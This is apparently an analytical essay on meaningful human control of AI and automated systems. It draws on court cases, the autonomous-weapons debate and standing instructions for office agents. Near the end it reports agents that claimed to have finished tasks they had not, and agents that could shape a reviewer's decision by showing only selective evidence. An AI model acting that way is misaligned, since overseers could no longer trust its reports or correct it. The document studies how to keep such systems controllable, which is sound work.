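American courts faced a version of this problem long before officials used algorithms, because senior officials have long signed papers that other people wrote. In Morgan v. United States (1936), the Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that market agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a full hearing, but the market agencies alleged that the Secretary had not heard or read the evidence or considered their briefs, and had only consulted his staff.

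The Supreme Court held that this, if true, would make the order invalid. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the evidence and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the Secretary had to consider and appraise it himself.

When the case went back for trial, the Secretary testified that the record had been on his desk and he had dipped into it from time to time. In 1938 the Supreme Court struck down the order because the agencies had never had a fair chance to answer the government's claims. It declined to discuss how much of the evidence the Secretary had examined, which left open whether skimming the record is enough.

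The dispute returned to the Court in 1941, after lawyers had again questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his subordinates. This time the Court said he should never have been questioned. Courts don't question judges about how they reached their judgments, and it thought administrators deserved the same respect. In 1971, in Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe, it allowed such questioning in some cases, such as when there is a strong showing of bad faith or the decision came without formal findings.

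American officials therefore have a duty to consider the evidence, but the people affected usually can't ask whether they did. Under the Morgan cases, courts generally presume that the official did, whereas the company in the Amsterdam case had to prove that its reviewers did real work.

Morgan concerns government officials who must hold a hearing, so it doesn't bind a company's clerk. If the same standard applied, the clerk could rely on the agent's summary of a contract, much as the Secretary could rely on a digest by his staff, but would still have to weigh the evidence before approving a payment, which would take more than fifteen seconds. The 1941 limit on asking about an official's mental processes would be a poor rule for the clerk's job. A cabinet member shouldn't be cross-examined about every order, especially after publishing formal findings. A clerk who gives 200 approvals a day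 publishes nothing, but the software can record which documents the clerk opened and for how long. An inspector could read that log without asking about anyone's mental processes.

### A biased report and an independent decision

Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011) dealt with a decision-maker who relied on someone else's accusation. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and Army reservist whose two supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that Staub said was invented. The other later reported that he had violated the warning's terms by leaving his desk without telling anyone, though Staub said he had left a voicemail. Linda Buck, the head of human resources, bore him no ill will. She relied on the accusation, reviewed his personnel file and fired him. When Staub complained that the first supervisor had fabricated the charge behind the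 warning, Buck didn't raise it with that supervisor.

A jury found for Staub, but the appeal court overturned the verdict because Buck had investigated the matter herself and hadn't relied wholly on the supervisors. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intending to get the employee punished, and the act is a proximate cause of the punishment. An independent investigation doesn't automatically break that link. The biased report can still be a cause if the investigator considers it without determining that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from it.

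This is a demanding standard for a reviewer. Suppose the purchasing agent reports that the photographer has billed twice for the same job. The clerk opens the photographer's file, sees that she has sent late invoices before, and approves the stop on her payments. In fact, the two invoices were for different jobs. The clerk reviewed the file but never checked the claim the decision depended on. By the reasoning in Staub, the agent's mistake would still be a cause of the stopped payments. To meet the standard, the clerk would have had to compare the two invoices.

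Staub is only a partial analogy, because it interprets a statute that forbids discrimination against members of the armed forces, and liability under that statute requires a hostile motive. A purchasing agent that misreads an invoice has no such motive. The Court also held only that Buck's decision didn't protect the hospital from liability. It didn't say that she wasn't the decision-maker, and liability is a separate question from whether an action counts as autonomous. A legislature could sensibly provide that a clerk's review takes a payment out of the category of automated decisions but doesn't excuse the company when the payment is wrong.

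### Reviews that were good enough

Courts and regulators have sometimes counted a human reviewer. The lower court did so in its 2021 ruling for Uber, which was overturned on appeal. The clearest other European example is a hypothetical from the ICO, in which software ranks job candidates on their interview answers. A recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult material such as CVs, and makes the final decision on each candidate. The ICO regards this as meaningful involvement.

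In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence imposed by a judge who had seen a risk score from a program called COMPAS. The score rated the defendant, Eric Loomis, a high risk. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because the program's owner kept its method secret. The court said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it accepted that the judge had relied on other factors and would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

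That conclusion rested largely on the judge's own account. Uber also described what its reviewers did, but the Amsterdam court wanted evidence. Part of the difference is that a sentencing judge hears both sides and gives reasons in open court, whereas nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers. Still, a judge who has seen a score may not know how much it affected the sentence, so Loomis is rather weak evidence that the human review worked.

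The recruiter and the judge both had information beyond the software's output, and both considered the particular person before the decision took effect. Uber could not show that its risk team had looked beyond the software's alerts or listened to a driver. If the purchasing agent's clerk opened the photographer's invoices, asked her about the apparent duplicate and wrote down her answer, the company would have evidence to show a court. This would be better evidence than having a second clerk look at the same summary, and it would cost less.

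## What is meaningful human control?

People have meaningful human control over a system when they can direct it according to their own reasons and are answerable for what it does. The phrase comes from a campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Philosophers later built a general theory of such control. Regulators now look for "meaningful" human involvement in loan refusals and job rejections, and the theory helps to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything without reading it.

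### A phrase for the weapons talks

*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". It quotes a British minister who told Parliament in March 2013 that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". It also cites the defence ministry, which had written two years earlier that letting a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal. A promise of human control does not rule out any weapon unless it specifies the kind of control, because somebody always sets some of a weapon's parameters before launch.

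Article 36 wanted human control over each attack and set three requirements. The people responsible need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must also be accountable for the outcome.

The group took its case to Geneva, where the states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were starting to discuss the subject. In a memo for the delegates, *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems*, Article 36 (2014) warned that putting a person "in" or "on" the loop doesn't guarantee control. The person might press a "fire" button every time a light came on, without any other information.

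*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person in a room with a light bulb. Each time the bulb goes on, the person presses a button and a weapon fires. The person fires the weapon every time but has no real control over it. The paper compares this person with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see. The pilot also relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. But the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation, and judges whether it is lawful to fire. So a reviewer who works quickly from a machine's information can still have real control.

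Their own standard has three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the military has tested the weapon and trained the people who use it. They thought some campaigners asked for too much. One group wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of calling off the attack, which would rule out even weapons as old as the catapult.

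Some real operators come close to the button-presser. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and a human has very little time to authorise firing. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a former operator who said that the human "just presses the button that gives the authorization". This need not be very alarming, since there is little to deliberate about when a mortar round is on its way. The important judgments come earlier, when people set the rules for the gun and decide to switch it on. Humans can therefore still control the weapon even when their approval at the moment of firing is almost worthless.

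### Guidance control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that a responsible person has "guidance control" over what they do, which requires two things.

One requirement is that the process that produces a decision must respond to reasons. In a wide enough range of circumstances, it must recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go outside and help an injured stranger, but be unable to act on it because of the phobia. The other requirement is that the decision process must be the person's own. They have to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for it. Someone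 who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, is still open to blame for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well but fail this second requirement, because the reasons are somebody else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from a single mind to a system of people, software and screens. If a commander acts through a weapon, or a company through a purchasing agent, the machine is part of the process that produces the decision, and the same two requirements apply to the whole process.

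This explains why presence isn't enough. A person in the loop may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter most, or may lack the information or options to do anything useful. Making a causal difference isn't enough either. The purchasing agent's clerk makes one, because no payment leaves the company until the clerk clicks. But someone can deliberately cause an outcome without being able to respond properly under the circumstances, or without understanding what the system can and can't do.

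### Tracking and tracing

The first condition of meaningful human control is tracking, which requires a decision-making system to be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the believer would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. Suppose an army uses a system to check whether there are children at a target. The system must report children if, and only if, they are there, and the attack must change accordingly. A weapon fails the condition if it detects the children and fires anyway, against its commander's reasons, or if it would have held fire had it detected them but didn't detect them.

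A system can get the right answers and still fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, seemingly without error. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the software was detecting the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects. The person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when the crash happens, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

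Both conditions are necessary, and neither requires anyone to approve each action. The relevant reasons don't have to be the operator's. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws even when its passenger is in a hurry. Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is guilty for that reason.

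Article 36 pointed out in a 2014 memo that a weapon searching for the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine might pick out a school bus. If the bulb lights up for a bus, the button-presser still presses the button. The arrangement as a whole might still track the right reasons if whatever controls the bulb can reliably tell buses from tanks. But then the control comes from the people who designed and deployed the sensors, and the presser adds nothing to it. The presser also understands nothing about the weapon, so if anyone satisfies the tracing condition, it is someone else.

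At fifteen seconds per approval, the clerk sees only a supplier's name and an amount. A payment to a fraudster's bank account would surely go through, because the clerk never looks at the bank details. But if the agent ordered ten times too much toner, the clerk might well notice the strange amount. So the same review makes the company responsive to one kind of error and not the other. The 198 correct approvals a day are no evidence of whether the clerk would catch either error, just as the photographs of wolves in snow were no evidence that the software recognised wolves.

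Tracking depends on what a person would have done if the software had been wrong, so it also separates the careful loan officer from the colleague who reads nothing. Neither the EU guidelines nor the SCHUFA judgment could do this. The drawback is that ordinary records only show what did happen, so somebody has to test what the reviewer would have done, for example by slipping a known error in among the real cases. The words "demonstrably and verifiably" suggest that this testing is the operator's job, much as the Amsterdam court expected Uber to prove that its reviewers had investigated.

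The theory doesn't set a threshold for responsiveness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the standard to vary with the setting, so that a robot in a hospital should be more responsive to a user's distress than one in a shop. If the clerk would catch half of all fraudulent payments, a legislature would still have to decide whether that is enough.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Suppose the clerk knows that the company will hold the reviewer responsible for bad payments, but doesn't know that the agent accepts new bank details from any convincing email. The engineers know about this weakness but assume that the clerk checks the details. Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of knowledge, and here nobody does. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that the system does harm and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven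 give a military example in which programmers understand a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon.

A legislature can formally close the gap by declaring someone responsible. But blaming that person is unfair if they lacked the knowledge or opportunity to prevent the harm, and a criminal court may refuse to convict them. Tracing requires someone who is able and motivated to prevent an accident, not just someone to blame afterward.

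Madeleine Clare Elish called the opposite failure a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they had little control over, and this protects the people who built the system or chose to use it.

DiNapoli, an American army lawyer, illustrates this with the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. In its first report, the Navy blamed complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedure, and it later charged the captain with homicide. But the ship had a fairly new touch-screen steering system, and in its backup mode one station could unilaterally take over the steering from another. Control passed between stations by accident, and the confused crew turned into the tanker's path. The National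 Transportation Safety Board found that the design had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli cites reporting that nobody who developed or deployed the system had faced any known consequences.

The sailors did make mistakes, so they weren't merely scapegoats. Still, the Navy could punish them far more easily than it could fix the steering system. A company with a careless purchasing agent has the same temptation to blame the clerk who reviews payments instead of fixing the agent. It can write into the job description that the clerk is responsible for every approved payment, which determines who gets fired after a fraud but doesn't help the clerk spot it.

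### Is the phrase too vague for a law?

Horowitz and Scharre worried that without a definition, meaningful human control could become "an empty platitude". It also wasn't clear what humans were supposed to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people had dropped Article 36's reference to individual attacks, so the phrase could also mean control over weapon systems or their critical functions.

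Supporters regard some of this vagueness as useful. *Filling the Empty Box*, from the European Society of International Law, credits the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" that helps governments with different positions keep talking. Roff and Moyes's briefing for the 2016 talks, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, treats the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that negotiators still have to agree on a definition.

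That is a decent defence of using the phrase in negotiations, but it works poorly for a statute, because people have to comply with a statute while its meaning is still disputed. Britain could leave "meaningful human involvement" undefined in its data law because it has a regulator to write criteria, and even those are still in draft. A weapons treaty might have no such regulator. The tracking and tracing conditions make the idea much more precise, but they leave lawyers plenty of room to dispute which reasons are "relevant" and how much responsiveness is "sufficient".

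### Does control require someone to be watching?

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that some versions of the principle of meaningful human control are really "bans in disguise". If a human must directly control each attack, no weapon that chooses its own targets after launch can comply, however carefully people use it. The rule would also prohibit many anti-missile defences that hardly anyone objects to.

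The objection fits some campaigners better than others. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, by Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch, calls for control over individual attacks and openly concludes that only a prohibition can guarantee it. Article 36, which Wood also criticises, accepted in 2013 that one attack may include several targets, and its 2014 memo described how commanders control existing weapons by limiting where and for how long the weapons search. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff insists that the concept has never required direct physical control or a human to pull the trigger for every shot.

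Wood proposes control through limits set in advance. An anti-tank weapon might be able to tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users could keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it only at night when farmers are at home. Nobody watches the weapon after launch, but people have used what they know about its weaknesses to limit what it can hit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept much of this, since they suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists.

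They disagree about tracking. Wood sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees, forgetting that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and needs a warmer room. The thermostat can't respond to that moral reason, but it is obviously under his control; he just used it thoughtlessly. Likewise, a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun but not where the bullets land.

Wood is right about how people ordinarily use the word "control", but his sense of the word would be a bad basis for deciding whether an action is supervised. In that sense, the clerk who approves 200 payments unread also has control and merely uses it negligently, so every unread approval would count as supervision. Wood also assumes that the people who deploy these systems act in good faith, which is reasonable in an argument about what conscientious soldiers may do. The assumption doesn't suit a threshold test,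 because the test gives companies a financial reason to pretend that they supervise their systems.

The party responsible for a harm isn't always the one who controlled it. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm that nobody there could have prevented. In an old philosophical example, a captain orders Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. Jim controls who dies, but the responsibility traces back to the captain. These cases don't refute the theory, because it concerns moral responsibility and offers only necessary conditions for control. But like Staub, they are a reason for a statute to treat supervision and liability separately.

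### Approving targets in 2026

The UN experts' draft text now refers to "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control". According to Wood, this is probably because some governments found the older phrase too political. The International Committee of the Red Cross still prefers the older phrase and uses it in the full title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), which calls on states to preserve such control.

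Much of the worry has moved from weapons that fire by themselves to software that recommends targets to people. At a UN meeting in Geneva on 16 June, Bode (2026), a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, described "nominal human control", where people seem to perform important legal and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. A human has the final say on recommended targets, but Bode argues that this guarantees very little. She wants users to be able to check the software's output against other intelligence and challenge it, and she wants armed forces to keep records for passing concerns up and down the chain of command. These remedies are sensible, but checking takes time, and militaries buy this software largely to save time.

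Governments haven't agreed to require any of this. On 21 November, the weapons convention's review conference gave its expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention works by consensus, so opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

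The war on Iran that began in February 2026 shows how little outsiders may learn about human review even after a disaster. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, but we can't tell how long people spent reviewing each target without knowing how many reviewers there were. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

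Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but also that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Even if an officer approved the strike, that might not have protected the school. If the intelligence file still listed the school as a legitimate target, an officer who consulted only that file could have studied it for an hour and approved the strike anyway. To stop it, the officer would have needed to see a recent photograph or hear the warnings that others reportedly ignored.

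## Can an agent be under human control without step-by-step approval?

An AI agent that works unattended all day could still meet both conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the agent to respond to the relevant human reasons, and the tracing condition requires someone to understand the agent and know that they are responsible for its effects. Whether a real agent meets both conditions depends largely on which reasons it responds to and how it learns of them when nobody is there to explain.

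### Sending the draft and keeping the secret

People usually have several reasons for a single action. A driver may steer right because she wants to leave the motorway, get home, and be well rested for work tomorrow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange such reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons, like the intention to brake, are simple and usually close in time to the action. Distal reasons, which include plans, values and laws, are broader and more remote, and may belong to people other than the driver.

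Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's main example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. The car responded to its driver's proximal reasons. It steered itself because he wanted it to, and it would have slowed down if he had braked. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car didn't respond to that. It didn't detect the lorry, and when he ignored its warnings to take the wheel, it didn't pull over and stop. They conclude that more human intervention doesn't always mean more control, because better automation would have served this driver's plans better.

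An office agent can fail in the same way. Baum and colleagues return to their example of a research-group head whose "Secretary Agent" handles her mail. Several correspondents ask for an unpublished manuscript that bears on their discussions, and the agent sends it to each of them. It has a decent reason every time, but after half a dozen emails the manuscript has circulated far more widely than her commitment to confidentiality allows. The agent also declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full calendar. Over the week it turns away mostly students, who tend to ask at short notice, though she considers supervising them one of her main duties. She might well have approved each refusal if the agent had asked.

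Sometimes the conflict arises within a single instruction, as when she tells the agent to send a draft now and the draft contains a collaborator's confidential data. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a simple scheme in which a system follows a proximal reason only if no more distal reason conflicts with it. In one of their examples, a car using this scheme overrides a tired driver and makes him stop to help at the scene of an accident. They don't advocate such cars, and they accept that reasonable people will disagree about which reasons should win. The agent with the draft should usually point out the conflict and ask, because flatly refusing to send it would be a nuisance if the collaborator had already given permission.

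### Reasons people have and reasons they ought to have

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is whatever moves someone to act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, if Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

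Veluwenkamp thinks tracking must concern normative reasons. The theory of meaningful human control owes much of its appeal to theories of personal responsibility, which need normative reasons to explain why a drug addict lacks control. The addict reliably responds to her own desires, but she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

Letting an agent resist its user's instructions makes sense when the user is wrong about the facts. If the head of purchasing wants to pay a fake invoice that she thinks is genuine, a good purchasing agent will stop and tell her. Resistance is less attractive when the dispute is about values. Suppose she wants to pay every freelancer on the last day the contract allows. An agent that paid them early because it thought she should be more generous might be doing the right thing, but it would hardly be under her control. It seems better to let agents challenge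 their users' factual mistakes and to let legislators decide whether to change stingy but lawful policies.

Veluwenkamp also raises a problem about responsibility. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is a reason for everybody. If so, a car's designer and its operator have the same normative reasons, and we can't determine which of them is responsible for a crash from the fact that the car tracks those reasons. He prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons attach to a person's role. The research-group head has reason to maintain confidentiality as a member of her university and to mentor as a supervisor. Veluwenkamp's solution is simpler, and a legislature could implement it by requiring each company to name a responsible person who understands the agent.

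### The argument for standing instructions

Baum and colleagues argue that people must exercise some of their control before the agent acts. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If a person must approve every action, the agent loses the autonomy that made it worth using.
2. If a person only reviews the overall results, harmful patterns come to light after they have done their harm.
3. Such patterns are harmful because they conflict with distal reasons, and an agent can respond to those reasons only if it has them before it starts.
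4. Human assistants absorb these reasons through training and conversation. AI agents don't reliably do so, which means that someone has to spell the reasons out.
5. The person in charge must therefore set standing instructions, inspect what the agent does under them, and revise them.

Standing instructions are rules and limits set before an agent starts work. They also determine when the agent must stop and ask a human, so Baum and colleagues, who call them a "normative agenda", want them to complement approval and intervention.

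The approach has a precedent in Thomas Sheridan's work on how people supervise automated machinery. He divided the supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the results. As machines do more, monitoring becomes less practical, so more of the supervisor's useful work happens before and after the machine runs.

I don't think anyone could seriously dispute the first step as it stands, though it only rules out approving everything.

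Baum and colleagues accept that a company can still require approval for a few actions. The second step needs more care, because their remedy includes reviewing results periodically. They add a written standard to compare the results with, and a duty to change the agent's instructions afterwards. A weekly review is adequate for the students, who can have their meetings next week, but it comes too late when money has already gone to a fraudster.

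The fourth step is somewhat overstated. Language models learn a lot about professional norms in training, and a good one has probably learned that unpublished manuscripts are confidential. But it may not have the information that this professor is stricter about confidentiality than her university, so she still has good reason to write that down.

### Instructions for the purchasing agent

Baum and colleagues expect standing instructions to cover the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh when the rules run out, and the triggers for asking a human. The head of purchasing might write something like this:

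- Purpose: Keep the offices supplied and pay genuine invoices on time. If you can't tell whether an invoice is genuine, pay late rather than risk paying a fraudster.
- Limits: Order only from approved suppliers. Pay only into accounts on the approved list, which you cannot change. The payment software blocks all other payments.
- Considerations: Late payment hurts a freelancer more than a large firm. Never split an order to avoid a limit.
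- Ask the clerk: Pass on every request to change bank details. Ask before withholding money from an individual, and before doing anything these instructions don't cover. The ordering software holds any order for more than three times the usual quantity until the clerk approves it.
- Inspection: Every Friday the head of purchasing compares the week's orders and payments with bank and delivery records, and revises these instructions.

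We can check tracking by asking what would happen if the facts were different. If a fraudster emails new bank details, the agent may accept the email as genuine, but the payment software will block the payment until the clerk adds the account to the list. This protects the company as long as the clerk phones the supplier on a known number. If the agent orders ten times too much toner, the ordering software holds the order. But if a genuine supplier bills for goods it never delivered, nothing in the instructions stops the payment, and the company won't discover the mistake until Friday at the earliest.

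The line about freelancers is harder to check because it works only if it influences the model's decisions. Baum and colleagues say an agent tracks its instructions only if its behaviour changes when the instructions change, and they suggest testing drafts in simulations. The company could run the same invoices through a test copy of the agent with and without that line. If the agent treats freelancers the same way both times, even in cases where the line should matter, the line has no effect.

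Tracing depends on what the head of purchasing understands. She satisfies it if she knows that convincing emails can fool the agent and that she will have to answer for the results. If she copied the instructions from the vendor's template without understanding the rule about bank details, she may not satisfy it, even though the agent behaves the same way.

Suppose these instructions send 12 of the 200 daily actions to the clerk. At three minutes each, the reviews take 36 minutes, compared with 10 hours for reviewing everything.

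### Who answers when something goes wrong

Baum and colleagues identify four points where this arrangement can fail. The table applies them to the purchasing agent.

| Failure | Example | Who must answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification: the instructions omit something important | No rule makes payment depend on delivery | The head of purchasing |
| Translation: the system can't turn the instructions into something the agent can use | The settings accept spending limits but not the point about freelancers | The agent's provider |
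| Compliance: the agent doesn't follow the instructions | It splits one large order into four small ones | The agent's provider |
| Inspection: nobody properly compares the agent's actions with the instructions | The head of purchasing skips Fridays, or the logs are unreadable | The head of purchasing if she skips the review, the provider if the logs are unreadable |

Sometimes the agent does harm even though none of these failures occurs. Baum and colleagues hold that the person who set the instructions still has "strict moral answerability" for any harm that her role required her to guard against. She owes the people affected an explanation, but she is open to blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor excuse it. She could justify it by showing that it was right, or excuse it by showing that she couldn't reasonably have known about a gap in her instructions. A student whose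 meetings the agent declined is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined them.

The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people are answerable for what they did only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. That may seem to rule out answering for harm they couldn't foresee, but Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that taking precautions is itself a way of responding to those reasons. The research-group head couldn't have predicted the particular email that leaked a confidential draft, but she had the chance to guard against leaks.

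This is a reasonable view of what she owes her collaborators, but a legislature can't use it to decide which actions are supervised, because someone who switches an agent on and never looks at it again is also answerable. Baum and colleagues also leave open who should pay compensation, and their account covers only cases where a single human, not an institution, is in charge. A company would at least have to put a particular person in charge of its purchasing agent before the account could apply.

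### Paperwork, surprises and disobedient agents

A company could write impressive instructions and regularly sign inspection forms without controlling its agent. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre". They admit that their framework doesn't prevent it, but argue that the framework makes the pretence easier to spot, because real instructions give reasons as well as rules, and real inspection looks for patterns across many actions. Written reasons aren't strong evidence of control, though, now that a language model can produce pages of them in seconds. Instructions that had changed after something went wrong would be better evidence.

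Another objection is that nobody can foresee every case. Baum and colleagues agree, and don't ask for complete instructions. The research-group head might let her agent decline unsolicited media requests, and then find that one came from an old collaborator who also writes for a newspaper. Baum and colleagues want her to explain her reasons, require the agent to ask about unfamiliar cases, and improve the instructions as exceptions turn up. But the agent will ask only if it recognises a case as unfamiliar, and a forged invoice is dangerous because it looks routine. The company can learn from a mistake like ordering too much toner, but it might not recover from one that empties its bank account.

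The most serious worry is that the agent may be disposed to act differently from its instructions. Baum and colleagues therefore want safeguards that work whatever the agent is disposed to do, such as software that denies it certain tools or halts it when something looks wrong. They cite a study in which researchers deliberately provoked working agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. An inspector who read only the agent's reports would miss that, so the head of purchasing should use bank and delivery records.

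If providers can't make agents that reliably follow such instructions, Baum and colleagues say, organisations should postpone high-risk uses rather than settle for weaker oversight. They think the evidence suggests that current agents fall short. Their paper explains how people could control agents without approving every step, but it implies that nobody should yet rely on this method where the stakes are high.

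### When the model interprets its own instructions

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, is more pessimistic. She writes about language-model agents that combine battlefield data from drones, satellites and intercepted messages. They are useful because they take initiative, interpret messy information, break goals into smaller ones and remember past events. The same abilities let them choose which evidence to collect, which sensors to rely on and when to consult a human. She argues that even if programmers write an explicit rule about when to ask, a language model interprets what the rule requires. An agent might remember that shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, and go ahead at a lower level of confidence without asking anyone.

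Having a human approve the final strike doesn't solve this problem. Davidovic compares the agent to a police officer who shows a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaves out video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings charges in good faith, but the officer has effectively determined the outcome. She also rejects the reply that people already exercised their judgment when they developed and tested the system. At minimum, she requires human judgment to be a key part of what explains and justifies an outcome. She thinks an agent that keeps revising its goals and drawing on its memory puts too much distance between the outcome and what its developers or commanders intended.

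That objection also applies to standing instructions, since people write them in advance too, but it applies much more strongly to some than to others. No language model interprets the list of approved bank accounts. If an auditor asks why a payment went to a particular account, a large part of the answer is that the clerk checked the account and added it to the list. The objection applies more strongly to the advice about freelancers, because the model works out what that advice means in each case. Davidovic recommends that these systems include parts that no language model interprets.

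A purchasing department can express many of its most important limits as lists and numbers, but an army can't do that when it has to judge whether a truck is carrying soldiers or a family. Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest in the cases she has in mind, and she limits her conclusion to a subset of agents used in lethal operations. But an office clerk could still end up in the prosecutor's position if the agent asks permission to withhold the photographer's pay and shows the clerk only the suspicious invoices.

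### Are standing instructions more than design?

Baum and colleagues believe their approach fits the oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. They argue that readable records of the agent's work help overseers monitor it, and that instructions that include reasons help them interpret its output. The power to revise the instructions, together with triggers and a stop button, helps them override it. The claim about interpretation is weak, since well-written instructions don't explain why the agent did a particular thing. Their overall reading is still plausible, because Article 14 concerns control of a system in use and doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision.

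Baum and colleagues would make the organisation using the agent responsible for its instructions, and the provider responsible for building an agent that can follow them. They don't know whether writing detailed instructions could count as substantially modifying a high-risk system, which would give the organisation a provider's duties under the Act.

Britain's data protection regulator is stricter about decisions that affect people, and doesn't count design as human involvement because it happens before any particular case. Standing instructions involve people more than design does in some respects, because the people using the agent write them for a particular job, revise them after seeing real results, and can use them to have the agent refer specific cases to a human before it acts. But the regulator's objection still applies to any case that never reaches a human. For example, the head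 of purchasing wrote her instructions on Monday, before she knew anything about the invoice the photographer would send on Wednesday.

On a typical day, the clerk supervises the 12 actions that the instructions send for approval, provided the clerk reviews them properly. When the payment software blocks an account that isn't on the list, the company has in effect made that decision, just as the regulator reasons about a shop's rule on which payment cards it accepts. When the agent uses its own judgment without asking anyone, people may have a good deal of control over how it works in general, but no human has taken part in that decision.

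Baum and colleagues ask whether people control a system, while the British regulator asks whether a person took part in one decision. A legislature could sensibly let sound standing instructions count towards an oversight duty without letting them satisfy a threshold test for supervision. If they did satisfy it, a company could write a page of instructions, revise it now and then, and count all 200 of its agent's daily actions as supervised.

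## What must a reviewer know and be able to do?

When the purchasing agent stops and asks, a human takes part in the decision. That achieves nothing if the clerk can't tell a good payment from a bad one, or has no way to refuse it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to reduce the risks of an AI system, which they take to be the main purpose of oversight. They arrive at four conditions:

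- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what might go wrong and what would prevent it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly.

On this account, an overseer is effective only if all four conditions hold, so a company can't make up for a clerk's lack of knowledge by giving the clerk more authority.

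### Taking away one condition at a time

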